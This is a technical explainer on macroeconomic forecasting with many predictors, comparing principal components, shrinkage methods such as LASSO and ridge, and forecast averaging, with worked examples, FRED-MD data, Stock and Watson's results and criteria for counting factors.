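# Forecasting from many predictors with principal components and local principal components, compared with LASSO, other shrinkage methods and simple averages

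## The problem of having too many predictors

Forecasting with many predictors is a branch of statistics and econometrics that deals with predicting one series (the target) from a large collection of others (the predictors) when there are only a modest number of past observations. One common method replaces the predictors with a few weighted averages of them, called principal components, and forecasts from those. A local version recomputes the averages for each stretch of time. Other methods keep a few predictors and drop the rest, shrink the weights on all of them, or average forecasts from many small models. Since the late 1990s, researchers have compared these methods, mostly on macroeconomic and financial data. The usual notation is y for the target, h for the horizon (how many periods ahead the forecast looks), N for the number of predictors and T for the number of periods observed.

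### One target, 126 series

The standard data for forecasting US industrial production growth over the next twelve months, for example, come from FRED-MD, a free monthly data set that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for forecasting software, counts 126 series in the April 2026 file and 807 months, from January 1959 to March 2026. The labour market accounts for 31 of the series, interest and exchange rates for 22, prices for 20 and the stock market for only four. Most series are converted to growth rates or changes because the forecasting methods need series without a trend.

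The economists James Stock and Mark Watson compiled 76 series by hand in 1996 and later 215. Others updated Stock and Watson's collection from a commercial database whose licence forbade redistribution, and two researchers starting from the same raw figures could end up with different data. McCracken and Ng (2015) built the monthly database FRED-MD to address these problems. It doesn't include GDP, which comes out quarterly, so McCracken and Ng (2021) added FRED-QD, a quarterly companion with 248 series. FRED-QD has nearly as many predictors as observations, because only 269 quarters passed between the start of 1959 and March 2026.

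### What estimation costs

The simplest way to forecast from N predictors is to regress the target on all of them by ordinary least squares and put this month's values into the fitted equation. This requires estimating N coefficients, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the forecast, even if the target truly is a linear function of these predictors plus unforecastable noise of variance σ².

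The size of that error has an exact formula if the predictors are jointly normal with mean zero and the observations are independent of one another. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof. Given the matrix X of observed predictors, the errors in the coefficients have covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹. A new month's predictors, with covariance matrix S, turn them into a forecast error whose expected square is σ² times the trace of S(X′X)⁻¹. Under normality the average of (X′X)⁻¹ is S⁻¹/(T − N − 1). S cancels, the trace of the remaining identity matrix is N, and so

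expected squared forecast error = σ² + σ² × N/(T − N − 1).

With 200 observations and 100 predictors, the second term is 100/99 of σ², or about 101%, so estimating the coefficients roughly doubles the expected squared error. With three predictors, it adds 3/196 of σ², or about 1.5%. Correlation among the predictors makes the individual coefficient estimates erratic, but it doesn't change the expected squared forecast error, because S drops out of the formula.

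*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives the share of the target's variance that the predictors must explain in the population, not just in the sample, before least squares can be expected to predict as well as the target's mean. The last column below applies this formula, which is for cross-sectional data.

| Predictors (T = 200) | Added error, share of noise variance | Share of variance needed to match the mean |
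|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 11% | 11% |
| 50 | 34% | 26% |
| 100 | 101% | 51% |
| 150 | 306% | 76% |

The last column shows the favourable case, in which every observation has equal influence on the fit. A few months with extreme values, such as those in a financial crisis, raise the requirement. Better-behaved predictors would not help much. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves a lower bound of σ²N/(T − N + 1) for any distribution of the predictors, which is still 99% of σ² with 100 predictors and 200 observations.

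Economic data violate the independence assumption, so these figures are only a rough guide to size. For the forecaster with 126 series and all 807 months since 1959, the formula gives about 19%, and adding last month's value of each series raises this to 45%. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, note that forecasters in finance commonly estimate on only the latest 60 or 120 months because old relationships stop holding. With 126 predictors and 120 months, least squares has no unique solution.

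### Compress, shrink or average

Compression means forecasting from a few combinations of the predictors. Replacing N predictors with r fixed combinations loses some of the signal. Sudjianto and Burakov's paper also shows exactly when the smaller regression still forecasts better. The variance of the lost signal must be below σ²(N − r)/(T − N − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of observations. With 200 observations, replacing 100 predictors with three averages improves the forecast if the lost signal's variance is below about 98% of the noise variance. With 2,000 observations, the limit falls to about 5%. The result requires combinations fixed in advance, whereas a forecaster computes principal components from the data, which adds another error.

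Shrinkage keeps the predictors and pulls their coefficients towards zero, accepting some bias in return for less estimation error. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β to minimise

Σₜ (yₜ₊ₕ − c − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢₜ)² + λ Σᵢ βᵢ²

while LASSO, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", minimises

Σₜ (yₜ₊ₕ − c − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢₜ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

The first part of each is the ordinary sum of squared errors, and λ sets how heavily large coefficients are penalised. At λ = 0 both reduce to least squares. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so ridge keeps every predictor with at least a small weight. The absolute penalty rises at the same rate from zero onwards, so a weak predictor gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Forecasters usually standardise the predictors first, since otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. They commonly pick λ by cross-validation, which involves splitting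 the sample into five or ten blocks, fitting the model on all but one, measuring the error on the one left out, and repeating this for each block. Pesaran and Smith warn that the usual justification for cross-validation requires independent observations and stable coefficients, which economic series rarely have.

The third route avoids the big regression by fitting N small ones, each with a single predictor, and taking the simple average of their N forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, finds wide agreement that the simple average is hard to beat. Weights tuned to each forecast's record should do better in theory but often do worse in practice, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Part of the explanation is that equal weights don't have to be estimated, which avoids the estimation problem shown in the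 table above. The gain from averaging depends on the forecasts making different errors, and forecasts built from overlapping information tend to make similar ones.

### Sparse and dense problems

The best choice of method depends largely on how the useful information is spread across the predictors. LASSO suits sparse problems, in which a few predictors contain the useful information and the rest are noise. When nearly all of them contain a little, the problem is called dense, and ridge regression and principal components are better suited to it.

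In the model used in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021), each coefficient is non-zero with probability q, and the non-zero ones come from a normal distribution whose variance sets the amount of shrinkage. The paper estimates q and the variance on six well-known data sets, including US economic activity and the return on US shares over safe assets. The estimates clearly favoured a handful of predictors in only one data set, on crime rates across US states. In the other five, larger models with more shrinkage were more likely, and it was largely unclear which predictors belonged in them. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri acknowledge that the normal distribution may be a poor assumption. In their simulations, the method also tended to favour too few predictors when there was little to predict. That bias runs against their finding in favour of larger models,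 which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

Whether a problem is dense depends partly on how the predictors are represented, as Giannone and colleagues point out. If only the first principal component matters, the problem is sparse in the components but dense in the original series. LASSO can still be useful in a dense problem. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025), which uses genetic data, shows that when hidden common causes drive the predictors, several non-overlapping subsets can predict about equally well. LASSO may then forecast reasonably well, even though its choice of predictors means very little.

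### Testing a forecast on the past

In-sample fit cannot show whether extra predictors improve forecasts, because adding predictors never worsens the fit of least squares. Forecasters instead simulate the forecasts they would have made in the past. For January 1970, for example, they estimate the model on data up to that month, forecast growth over the next twelve months and record the error. They then repeat these steps for February. The last observation they can use to estimate the model in January 1970 pairs the predictors from January 1969 with growth over the following year, because the outcomes for later predictors were not yet known.

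A recursive, or expanding, window keeps all earlier data at each step. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation each time a new one arrives. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses a rolling window of 400 observations and obtains 487 forecasts. Rolling windows adapt faster when relationships change, but they make T smaller and can discard data that are still relevant. Pesaran and Smith recall that models estimated on the calm years before the 2008 financial crisis did not reflect earlier turbulence.

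Forecasts are usually scored by relative mean squared error, which is a method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of a benchmark. A value below 1 means the method improves on the benchmark. When McCracken and Ng added a second principal component to a forecast of industrial production one month ahead, the mean squared error fell from 35.74 to 35.39, a ratio of 0.99. Twelve months ahead, it rose from 9.22 to 11.20, a ratio of 1.21. In macroeconomics the benchmark is often an autoregression, a forecast from the target's own past. Finance papers tend to use the historical mean and report an out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the relative mean squared error, as in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026). *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) also reports an out-of-sample R², but its benchmark is the mean of the test period itself, which no forecaster could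 have known, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

A ratio of 0.97 may be due to chance. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) sets out the Diebold–Mariano test for checking this. The test takes the difference between the two methods' squared errors at each date, averages these differences, divides by an estimate of their standard deviation and multiplies by the square root of the number of forecasts. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The standard deviation is hard to estimate because forecasts several months ahead overlap, which makes their errors correlated. In short samples, the test with the usual estimates rejects equal accuracy too often. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original statistic was 2.79, well above 1.96. Three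 standard versions of the test also rejected equal accuracy, but four versions designed to be more reliable in short samples did not.

A failure to reject is also weak evidence, since the test may lack the power to find a real difference. The ordinary critical values do not apply when one model contains the other, as when components are added to an autoregression, so McCracken and Ng simulated their own for that comparison. They also ran 96 tests between data sets and found nine significant differences at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about five.

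### How future information leaks in

Later data most commonly leaks into a replay of past forecasts through standardization, which looks harmless. Before computing principal components, forecasters subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they use the whole sample for this, the standardized value for 1975 depends on what happened in 2008. McCracken and Ng saw the problem in an index that adds up a component month by month. Because they had subtracted full-sample means, the index had to return to zero at the end of the sample, whatever the economy was doing. They recomputed it with means that used only past months.

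Choosing a model with later data also leaks information into a forecasting test. In their test, McCracken and Ng fixed the number of lags using data up to 2003, although the forecasts began in 1970. This matters little for their purpose, which is to compare data sets under one common model, but it would make a method presented as usable in 1970 look more accurate than it was. Choosing λ or the number of components on the full sample causes the same problem.

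Statistical agencies also revise their figures for years, so today's file contains numbers that nobody had at the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by using vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood at each date. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers them back to August 1999 for the monthly set and May 2018 for the quarterly one. Vintages also show which values were not yet available. McCracken and Ng report that the July 2019 quarterly file lacked 41 values for the quarter just ended, the August file lacked 18, and the September file lacked none. A test that uses the completed data for a July forecast therefore includes 41 values that a forecaster would not have had.

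Revisions also affect how forecasts are evaluated, because researchers must choose which published figures to score them against. Shin and Schor compared the professionals' forecasts of current-quarter output growth for 1985 to 2007 with those of an autoregression. Measured against the first published figures, the professionals' root mean squared error was 0.81 times the autoregression's, a difference significant at the 5% level. Against the figures published one quarter later, it was 0.88 times the autoregression's, and the difference was no longer significant.

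## 1998 to 2002: forecasting from a few principal components

Economists have long treated the business cycle as a movement shared by many series. Analysts at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, tracked such movements with summary series called diffusion indexes. In *Diffusion Indexes* (1998), Stock and Watson borrowed the name for a few weighted averages of a large set of predictors, which they used to forecast US inflation and industrial production. In 2002 they published two articles that grew out of that paper. *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* sets out the theory, and *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* reports a larger forecasting test.

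### The factor model

The method rests on a factor model, in which a few unobserved series, called factors, each move many predictors at once. A predictor's loading on a factor is the strength of its response. With r factors collected in the vector Fₜ, the model has two equations:

xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + eᵢₜ

yₜ₊ₕ = β′Fₜ + γ′wₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

In the top equation, predictor i at date t is the sum of the factors, each multiplied by that predictor's loading, plus a noise term eᵢₜ specific to that predictor. In the bottom equation, the target h periods later depends on the same factors, a few observed series wₜ (usually the target's own past values) and an unforecastable error ε. The individual predictors do not appear in the bottom equation, so they are useful only for estimating the factors.

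Economists had used dynamic versions of this model since 1977, but mostly on small sets of series. They wrote down a full probability model and searched for the parameters that made the data most likely, which becomes impractical with hundreds of predictors. Stock and Watson instead chose the factors and loadings that together fit the predictors most closely, by minimising

(1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − λᵢ′Fₜ)².

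Both the loadings and the factors are unknown here, yet the problem needs no search. The principal components of the predictors solve it exactly.

### From the predictors to a forecast

Principal components come from the correlation matrix of the predictors. An eigenvector of that matrix is a set of weights, one per predictor, that the matrix rescales without changing their proportions. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Among all sets of weights whose squares sum to one, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue produces the combination with the most variance, and the eigenvalue equals that variance. The next eigenvector does the same among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A forecast takes five steps:

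1. Remove any trend from each predictor and standardise it, using only data up to the forecast date.
2. Compute the correlation matrix and take the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues.
3. For each date, multiply the predictors by the weights in each eigenvector and add up the results. This gives k components.
4. Regress the target h periods ahead on the components and, optionally, on the target's own lags, over all the dates for which the outcome is already known.
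5. Put the latest values into the fitted equation.

If some predictors have missing values, the forecaster can fill them in with the model's fitted values, recompute the components, and repeat until the filled-in values converge. Stock and Watson used this procedure to include series that began late or ended early.

The components do not identify the factors completely. Doubling a factor and halving its loadings leaves the predictors unchanged, and so does mixing several factors and adjusting the loadings to match. Giving a component an economic name is therefore risky. The forecast is not affected, because the coefficients in the step 4 regression adjust to offset any such rescaling or mixing.

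### An example with 100 predictors

Suppose each of 100 predictors equals one common factor plus its own noise. The factor and all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Each predictor then has variance 2 and any two have covariance 1, so every pairwise correlation is 0.5.

Multiplying this correlation matrix by a column of 100 ones gives 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 in every row. Equal weights are therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 50.5. The matrix halves any set of weights that sums to zero, so the other 99 eigenvalues are all 0.5. The eigenvalues add up to 100, the total variance of the standardised predictors, so the first component accounts for 50.5% of it.

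Because its weights are equal, the first component is proportional to the average of the predictors. Averaging leaves the factor unchanged but reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 1/100. The squared correlation between the component and the factor is therefore 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99%, compared with 50% for a single predictor and about 91% for an average of ten.

Now suppose that next period's target equals today's factor plus noise of variance 1, and that the forecaster has 200 independent observations. If everything is normally distributed, the formula for the cost of estimating coefficients gives these expected squared errors:

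| Forecast based on | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The factor itself, with a known coefficient | 1.000 |
| The average of all 100 predictors | 1.015 |
| One predictor | 1.508 |
| Least squares on all 100 predictors | 2.030 |

Least squares on all 100 predictors does worse than a regression on any one of them, although together they contain almost all the information about the factor. Their average keeps that information and needs only one coefficient. The example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it treats the equal weights as known.

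### When the components recover the factors

Stock and Watson proved that the estimated factors approach the true ones, apart from their sign, as N and T both grow, whichever grows faster. The result also holds if the forecaster computes more components than there are factors, since the leading components still approach the factors and the variance of the surplus ones shrinks to zero.

The proof requires pervasive factors, so each factor must keep contributing to the average variance of the predictors as their number rises. A factor that moved only ten series would fail this condition. The noise terms may be related to each other and to their own past, but only weakly. In the example above, if every pair of noise terms had a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 of them would leave a variance of 0.109 instead of 0.01. The average's squared correlation with the factor would fall to 90%, and adding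 predictors could never raise it above 91%. The theorem also excludes factors with persistent random trends.

The number of predictors, N, and the number of dates, T, both need to be large because in practice neither the factors nor the loadings are known. If the loadings were known, a regression across the predictors at a single date would estimate the factors at that date, and its error would vanish as N grew. If the factors were known, a regression over time for each predictor would estimate its loadings, and that error would vanish as T grew.

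A second theorem shows that, as N and T grow, the forecast from estimated components approaches the forecast made with the true factors and coefficients. The theorem assumes that the forecaster uses the right number of components, which statistical criteria can estimate. The forecast can still be poor, because even the true factors would not help much if they had little to do with the target.

Stock and Watson also allowed the loadings to drift, since few economic relationships stay fixed for forty years. Both results still hold if each loading moves by order 1/T per period, so that its total drift over the sample is of order 1/√T, and if the drifts are largely unrelated across predictors. Small unrelated drifts act like extra noise and cancel out in the average. The theorem does not cover a simultaneous shift in the loadings of many series, and large shifts of that kind are the reason for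 computing components locally in time.

These results apply to very large samples, so Stock and Watson ran simulations at realistic sizes. They measured how close the forecast from estimated factors came to the forecast from the true ones, with a score of 1 meaning that the two coincide. With five factors, 250 predictors and 100 periods, the score was 0.96. Drifting loadings lowered it to 0.93, and drift twice as fast lowered it to 0.89. When they combined drift with persistent factors, correlated noise and a quarter of the predictors unrelated to any factor, it fell to 0.71. Adding lagged effects of the factors, which doubled the number of factors to estimate, lowered it to 0.57. The method therefore handles any one of these problems much better than all of them together.

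### Forecasting industrial production

To test the method on real data, Stock and Watson used 149 monthly series starting in 1959 to forecast the growth of US industrial production over the following twelve months. They made a forecast every month from January 1970 to December 1997, restandardising the data and recomputing the components each time. They compared the method with an autoregression, a vector autoregression (in which output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate each depend on the past values of all three) and a regression on eleven leading indicators (series known for turning before the economy does).

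| Forecast | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.97 |
| Leading indicators | 0.86 |
| Principal components, number chosen by a criterion | 0.58 |
| One component | 0.94 |
| Two components | 0.62 |
| Three components | 0.55 |
| Four components | 0.56 |
| Principal components plus lags of output growth | 0.69 |

The autoregression's root mean squared error was 4.9 percentage points, so a mean squared error ratio of 0.58 means a root mean squared error of about 3.7 points. Nearly all of the gain came from adding the second and third components. Adding past output growth made the forecast worse, which suggests that the components already contained most of the predictive information in past growth and the extra coefficients only added estimation error.

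The leading indicators were hard to beat, because Stock and Watson had chosen them in 1989 partly for how well they had forecast over the previous two decades, which the test period includes. This makes the components' advantage more impressive. But the 336 forecasts overlap heavily, and 28 years contain only 28 separate twelve-month periods, so a few recessions account for much of the result.

### Eight series and 215 predictors

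The companion study extended the test to four measures of real activity and four price indexes, at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. Stock and Watson used 215 predictors from 14 categories, including output, employment, housing, interest rates and share prices. The table gives relative mean squared errors for forecasts twelve months ahead. The regressions for real activity contain only components, while those for prices also contain past changes in inflation. The column with a fixed number of components uses two for real activity and one for prices.

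| Target | Fixed number of components | Number chosen by a criterion | Leading indicators | Vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Personal income | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Employment | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Consumer prices | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
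| Consumer prices without food and energy | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Producer prices | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.29 |

The column in which a criterion chose the number of components from past data is a fairer guide to what a forecaster could have achieved, because nobody in 1970 knew that two components would suit real activity and one would suit prices. The fixed numbers look best, but the gains in this column are still considerable for industrial production, sales and consumer prices, and modest for employment and the consumption deflator.

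The estimates are also imprecise. The ratio of 0.55 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.25, so it is 1.8 standard errors below 1. With two components, none of the four real series has a ratio as much as two standard errors below 1. Stock and Watson found stronger evidence when they estimated the best weights for combining the component forecast of industrial production with the autoregression. The component forecast received a weight of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.15, so the autoregression added almost nothing.

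The components compared less favorably with other forecasts at short horizons. Six months ahead, the leading indicators had a ratio of 0.75 for employment, against 0.96 for the components when the criterion chose how many to use. Two years ahead, the leading indicators did worse than the autoregression for all four real series, while the components did better than it on all four, with ratios between 0.55 and 0.76.

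Past inflation was essential for the price forecasts. Without it, the ratio for consumer prices with one component rose from 0.64 to 1.60. A likely reason is that the study defined the target as average inflation over the next year minus inflation in the current month. A one-off price jump this month makes a fall in measured inflation likely, and an average over 215 series captures such a jump poorly.

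The first six components explained 39% of the variance of the 215 series, and the first twelve explained 53%. The first was related mainly to output and employment, and the second to interest rate spreads, unemployment and the use of industrial capacity. Although the first explained 14% of the variance and the second only 8.5%, the first alone did not help forecast industrial production twelve months ahead (a ratio of 1.03), and adding the second reduced the ratio to 0.55. Principal components are ordered by how much of the predictors' variance they explain, which need not match how useful they are for forecasting a particular variable.

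### How the gains held up

Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, noted that early results for factor models had been very promising but that several newer studies had found little or no improvement. They carried out a meta-analysis, combining results from existing studies of output and inflation forecasts. In the published version, *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (2008), which covered more studies, they concluded that factor models tended to beat small models but did slightly worse than averages of separate forecasts.

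Eickmeier's thesis, *On Economic Forecasting and International Linkages* (2007), gives the figures in a chapter based on that article. The chapter uses 50,520 comparisons from 52 studies, including some that estimate factors in other ways. Each comparison divides the root mean squared error of a factor forecast by that of a rival. Excluding outliers, the average ratio was 0.973. Against autoregressions and similar single-series models, it was 0.957 for output and 1.015 for inflation. In mean squared error, that is roughly an 8% gain for output and a 3% loss for inflation, compared with a 42% gain in the original industrial production test.

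Even the overall average somewhat overstates the performance of factor models, because more than a third of the comparisons are with regressions on one or a few indicators, which were easier to beat than autoregressions. Some of the more detailed conclusions also changed as studies were added. Eickmeier and Ziegler, using 46 studies, found that factor forecasts did better with rolling windows than with expanding ones, but Eickmeier, using 52, found the opposite for output.

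Averages over studies also conceal a change over time. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, split US forecasts at 1985, around the start of the Great Moderation, a long period of unusually stable output and inflation. They used 131 monthly series and estimated each model on the latest ten years of data. They reported errors relative to a naive forecast of constant growth or no change. Dividing their figures for an autoregression with factors by those for a plain autoregression gives the following ratios twelve months ahead:

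| Target | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Personal income | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Employment | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Consumer prices | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Producer prices | 0.64 | 1.06 |

The factors improved the forecasts of all seven targets in the earlier period, but in the later one they slightly improved two and made the other five worse. A test over the whole period would not have shown this change. For industrial production, the factor model's error over all the years was 0.63 times that of the naive forecast, but this ratio mostly reflects the years before 1985. Output was so volatile then that those years account for about three quarters of the naive forecast's total squared error, although they contain fewer than half the months.

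In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022, revised August 2026), Hamilton, Ma and Xi used expanding windows that began in 1967, which might have suited the factors better than a short ten-year window, and still found a decline. They added six lags of one component to an autoregression. For consumer price inflation twelve months ahead, the first component of the FRED-MD series gave a ratio of 0.62 in 1970–1996, 1.22 in 1997–2014 and 1.30 in 2015–2024. For industrial production at the same horizon, the ratio for the second component rose from 0.49 in 1970–1996 to 1.26 in 1997–2014. The components for these periods came from complete data files, so they contained some information from after the forecast dates. That should have helped the forecasts, so the later failures are stronger evidence against the components.

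The Chicago Fed National Activity Index also became less useful for forecasting inflation. It grew out of a 1999 study in which Stock and Watson found that the first component of real activity series gave the best forecasts of inflation. In tests by Hamilton and colleagues, adding the index to an autoregression reduced the error in forecasting inflation twelve months ahead by 30% in 1970–1996 but raised it by 71% in 2015–2024.

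The pandemic makes the latest period hard to judge. By the usual rule for outliers, 40 of the 126 series in FRED-MD had extreme values in April 2020 alone. To reduce sensitivity to such months, Hamilton and colleagues proposed regressing each series on its own values from at least two years earlier and computing the components from the residuals. This also avoids choosing a separate transformation for every series. Their version did better than the Chicago index in 2015–2024, but its first component still raised the error of year-ahead inflation forecasts by 49%.

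Some short-horizon gains lasted. The first FRED-MD component reduced the error in one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production in all three periods, with ratios of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.93.

D'Agostino and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, like principal components forecasts, lost most of their advantage over naive forecasts of output and inflation after 1985. Accuracy fell more for methods that used many series than for those that used only the target's past, which suggests that the relationships among the series changed. Their simulations support this explanation, because when they varied the estimated coefficients and the size of the shocks separately, the change in the coefficients accounted for more of the lost predictability.

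## 2002 to 2013: choosing the number of components

The number of principal components that improve a forecast can be larger or smaller than the number of factors that drive the predictors, because it also depends on the target. A factor may move most of the predictors but be unrelated to next year's inflation, in which case including its component only adds a coefficient to estimate. Inflation may also depend on a factor that has little effect on the predictors.

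In *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Bai and Ng (2002) introduced what became the standard way to count the factors in a large data set. They pointed out that Stock and Watson (1998) had instead looked for the number of components that minimised the forecast errors for one series.

### Counting the factors

Let V(k) be the average squared residual when k components are fitted to the predictors. V(k) falls with every component added, even a useless one, so the count needs a penalty. Bai and Ng choose the k that minimises

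ICp(k) = ln V(k) + k × g(N, T).

They propose three versions of the penalty g, shown below, where m is the smaller of N and T. The last two columns are for 207 series and 262 quarters, roughly the size of the panels researchers take from FRED-QD.

| Criterion | Penalty per component | Value | Required fall in residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICp1 | [(N + T)/NT] × ln[NT/(N + T)] | 0.041 | 4.0% |
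| ICp2 | [(N + T)/NT] × ln m | 0.046 | 4.5% |
| ICp3 | (ln m)/m | 0.026 | 2.5% |

Adding a component lowers the criterion only if ln V(k) falls by more than the penalty. Under ICp1, the component must explain 4.0% of the variance that the earlier components left unexplained. If those explained half of the total variance, the next one must explain another 2.0% of the total, equal to the variance of about four of the 207 standardised series.

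Bai and Ng proved that the criterion finds the right number of factors as N and T grow if the penalty meets two conditions. It must shrink to zero, because otherwise it could reject a true factor, which explains a roughly constant share of the variance. It must also shrink more slowly than 1/m, because components of pure noise explain a share of about that order. For independent noise of equal variance, the largest component explains about (1/√N + 1/√T)² of the total variance. With 207 series and 262 quarters that is 1.7%, so all three penalties are high enough to exclude it, ICp3 by the smallest margin.

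The usual criteria for choosing a regression model do not work for choosing the number of components. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) would add a penalty of 2/T per component, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) would add (ln T)/T. Neither penalty depends on N, although the factors are estimated from N series. In one of Bai and Ng's simulations, with one true factor, 60 series, 1,000 periods and a maximum of eight factors, AIC and BIC selected eight factors every time, while all three ICp criteria always selected one.

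The ICp criteria can also choose the wrong number of factors. With five true factors, 100 series and 40 periods, ICp1 chose 4.88 factors on average, ICp2 4.68 and ICp3 4.99. When Bai and Ng doubled the noise variance in every other period, these averages fell to 4.09, 3.37 and 4.93. With only ten series, all three criteria chose eight factors, the maximum allowed, whether the true number was one, three or five.

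*Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) proves that the criterion also misses factors, even in very large samples, for certain series in which shocks fade very slowly. The result applies to differenced data when T grows faster than N. One component then reduces V(k) by an amount of order 1/N, less than the penalty. A simultaneous change in many loadings makes the criterion count too many factors, because one factor whose loadings change looks like two in the full sample. Components computed locally in time have their own criterion.

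### Looking for a gap in the eigenvalues

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the analyst looks for the point where a steep fall becomes a gentle slope. In the earlier example, with one factor behind 100 predictors, the eigenvalues drop from 50.5 to 0.5, so the plot clearly points to one component. Economic data rarely show such a clear break. In Stock and Watson's 215 series, the first two components explained 14% and 8.5% of the variance, the next four about 4% each and the next six about 2.3% each, so two people could easily choose different numbers of components from the same plot.

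Some textbook rules avoid this judgement. *Dynamic factor and double PCA models for partially observed survival curves* (2026) mentions keeping enough components to explain 80% or 90% of the variance, or dropping every component with a variance below 1 (Kaiser's rule). Neither rule suits a large panel. Even twelve components explain far less than 80% of the variance in Stock and Watson's series. Kaiser's rule can keep components that are pure noise, because noise eigenvalues spread out in a finite sample. In the example with 100 predictors and one factor, 200 observations would produce about a dozen pure noise components with variances above 1.

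Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, formalize the scree plot by dividing each eigenvalue by the next largest and choosing the k with the highest ratio. As N rises, the eigenvalues that belong to factors grow without limit while the others stay bounded, so in a large panel the highest ratio should come at the boundary between them. The method needs no penalty, but one dominant factor can make the ratio at k = 1 so large that the other factors are missed. *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (2025) applies a ratio diagnostic to FRED-MD and to 207 series from FRED-QD, and finds one factor in each. In Stock and Watson's tests on older data, using only one component would have missed nearly all of the gain for industrial production.

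Onatski used differences between eigenvalues instead. In *Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models* (Onatski, 2009), the null hypothesis is that there are k₀ factors, and the alternative is that there are more, up to a stated maximum k₁. With γᵢ for the i-th largest eigenvalue, the test statistic is the largest value of

(γᵢ − γᵢ₊₁)/(γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ₊₂)

for i from k₀ + 1 to k₁. If only noise is left after k₀ factors, neighbouring gaps should be of similar size. An extra factor makes the gap below it much larger than the next. The eigenvalues here come from an estimate of how the series move together at one chosen frequency, such as that of the business cycle, so the test counts factors in a dynamic version of the model. Onatski also tabulated the critical values.

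A year later, *Determining the Number of Factors from Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) introduced an estimator of the number of factors rather than a test. It proves that the largest noise eigenvalues cluster around a single point, so the estimator counts the eigenvalues that are clearly above the cluster. This works even when the noise terms are substantially correlated with each other, which is common in macroeconomic data because many series measure nearly the same thing.

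### Counting the components that help the forecast

None of these methods uses the target. Suppose that 96 of 100 predictors respond to factor A and the other four to factor B, which is independent of A. Half of each predictor's variance comes from its factor. Next period's target equals B plus unforecastable noise, and B and the noise each have variance 1.

The first component is the average of the 96 series and explains 48.5% of the variance of the predictors. It does not help forecast this target, so the expected squared error is 2.0, the same as with no predictors. The second component is the average of the other four series and explains only 2.5% of the variance, but adding it cuts the expected squared error to 1.2 (ignoring errors in estimating the weights and coefficients).

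Adding the second component lowers ln V(k) by 0.050. With 200 observations, the penalty is 0.063 under ICp1, 0.069 under ICp2 and 0.046 under ICp3, so ICp1 and ICp2 would exclude the only useful component. In a regression of the target on the components, adding the second component lowers the log residual variance by 0.51, so any reasonable criterion would include it. Factor B is weak, and other methods handle weak factors by using the target to construct the components.

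The simplest way to bring in the target is to apply AIC or BIC to the forecasting regression. If s²(k) is the average squared residual from regressing the target on the first k components, the criteria are

AIC(k) = ln s²(k) + 2k/T

BIC(k) = ln s²(k) + k (ln T)/T.

With 262 quarters, AIC keeps another component if doing so reduces the residual variance by at least 0.8%, while BIC requires a reduction of at least 2.1%. Both criteria treat the components as known. They also assume uncorrelated errors, but when forecasting several periods ahead, the errors overlap. The sample then contains less information than 262 independent observations would, so the penalties are probably too small.

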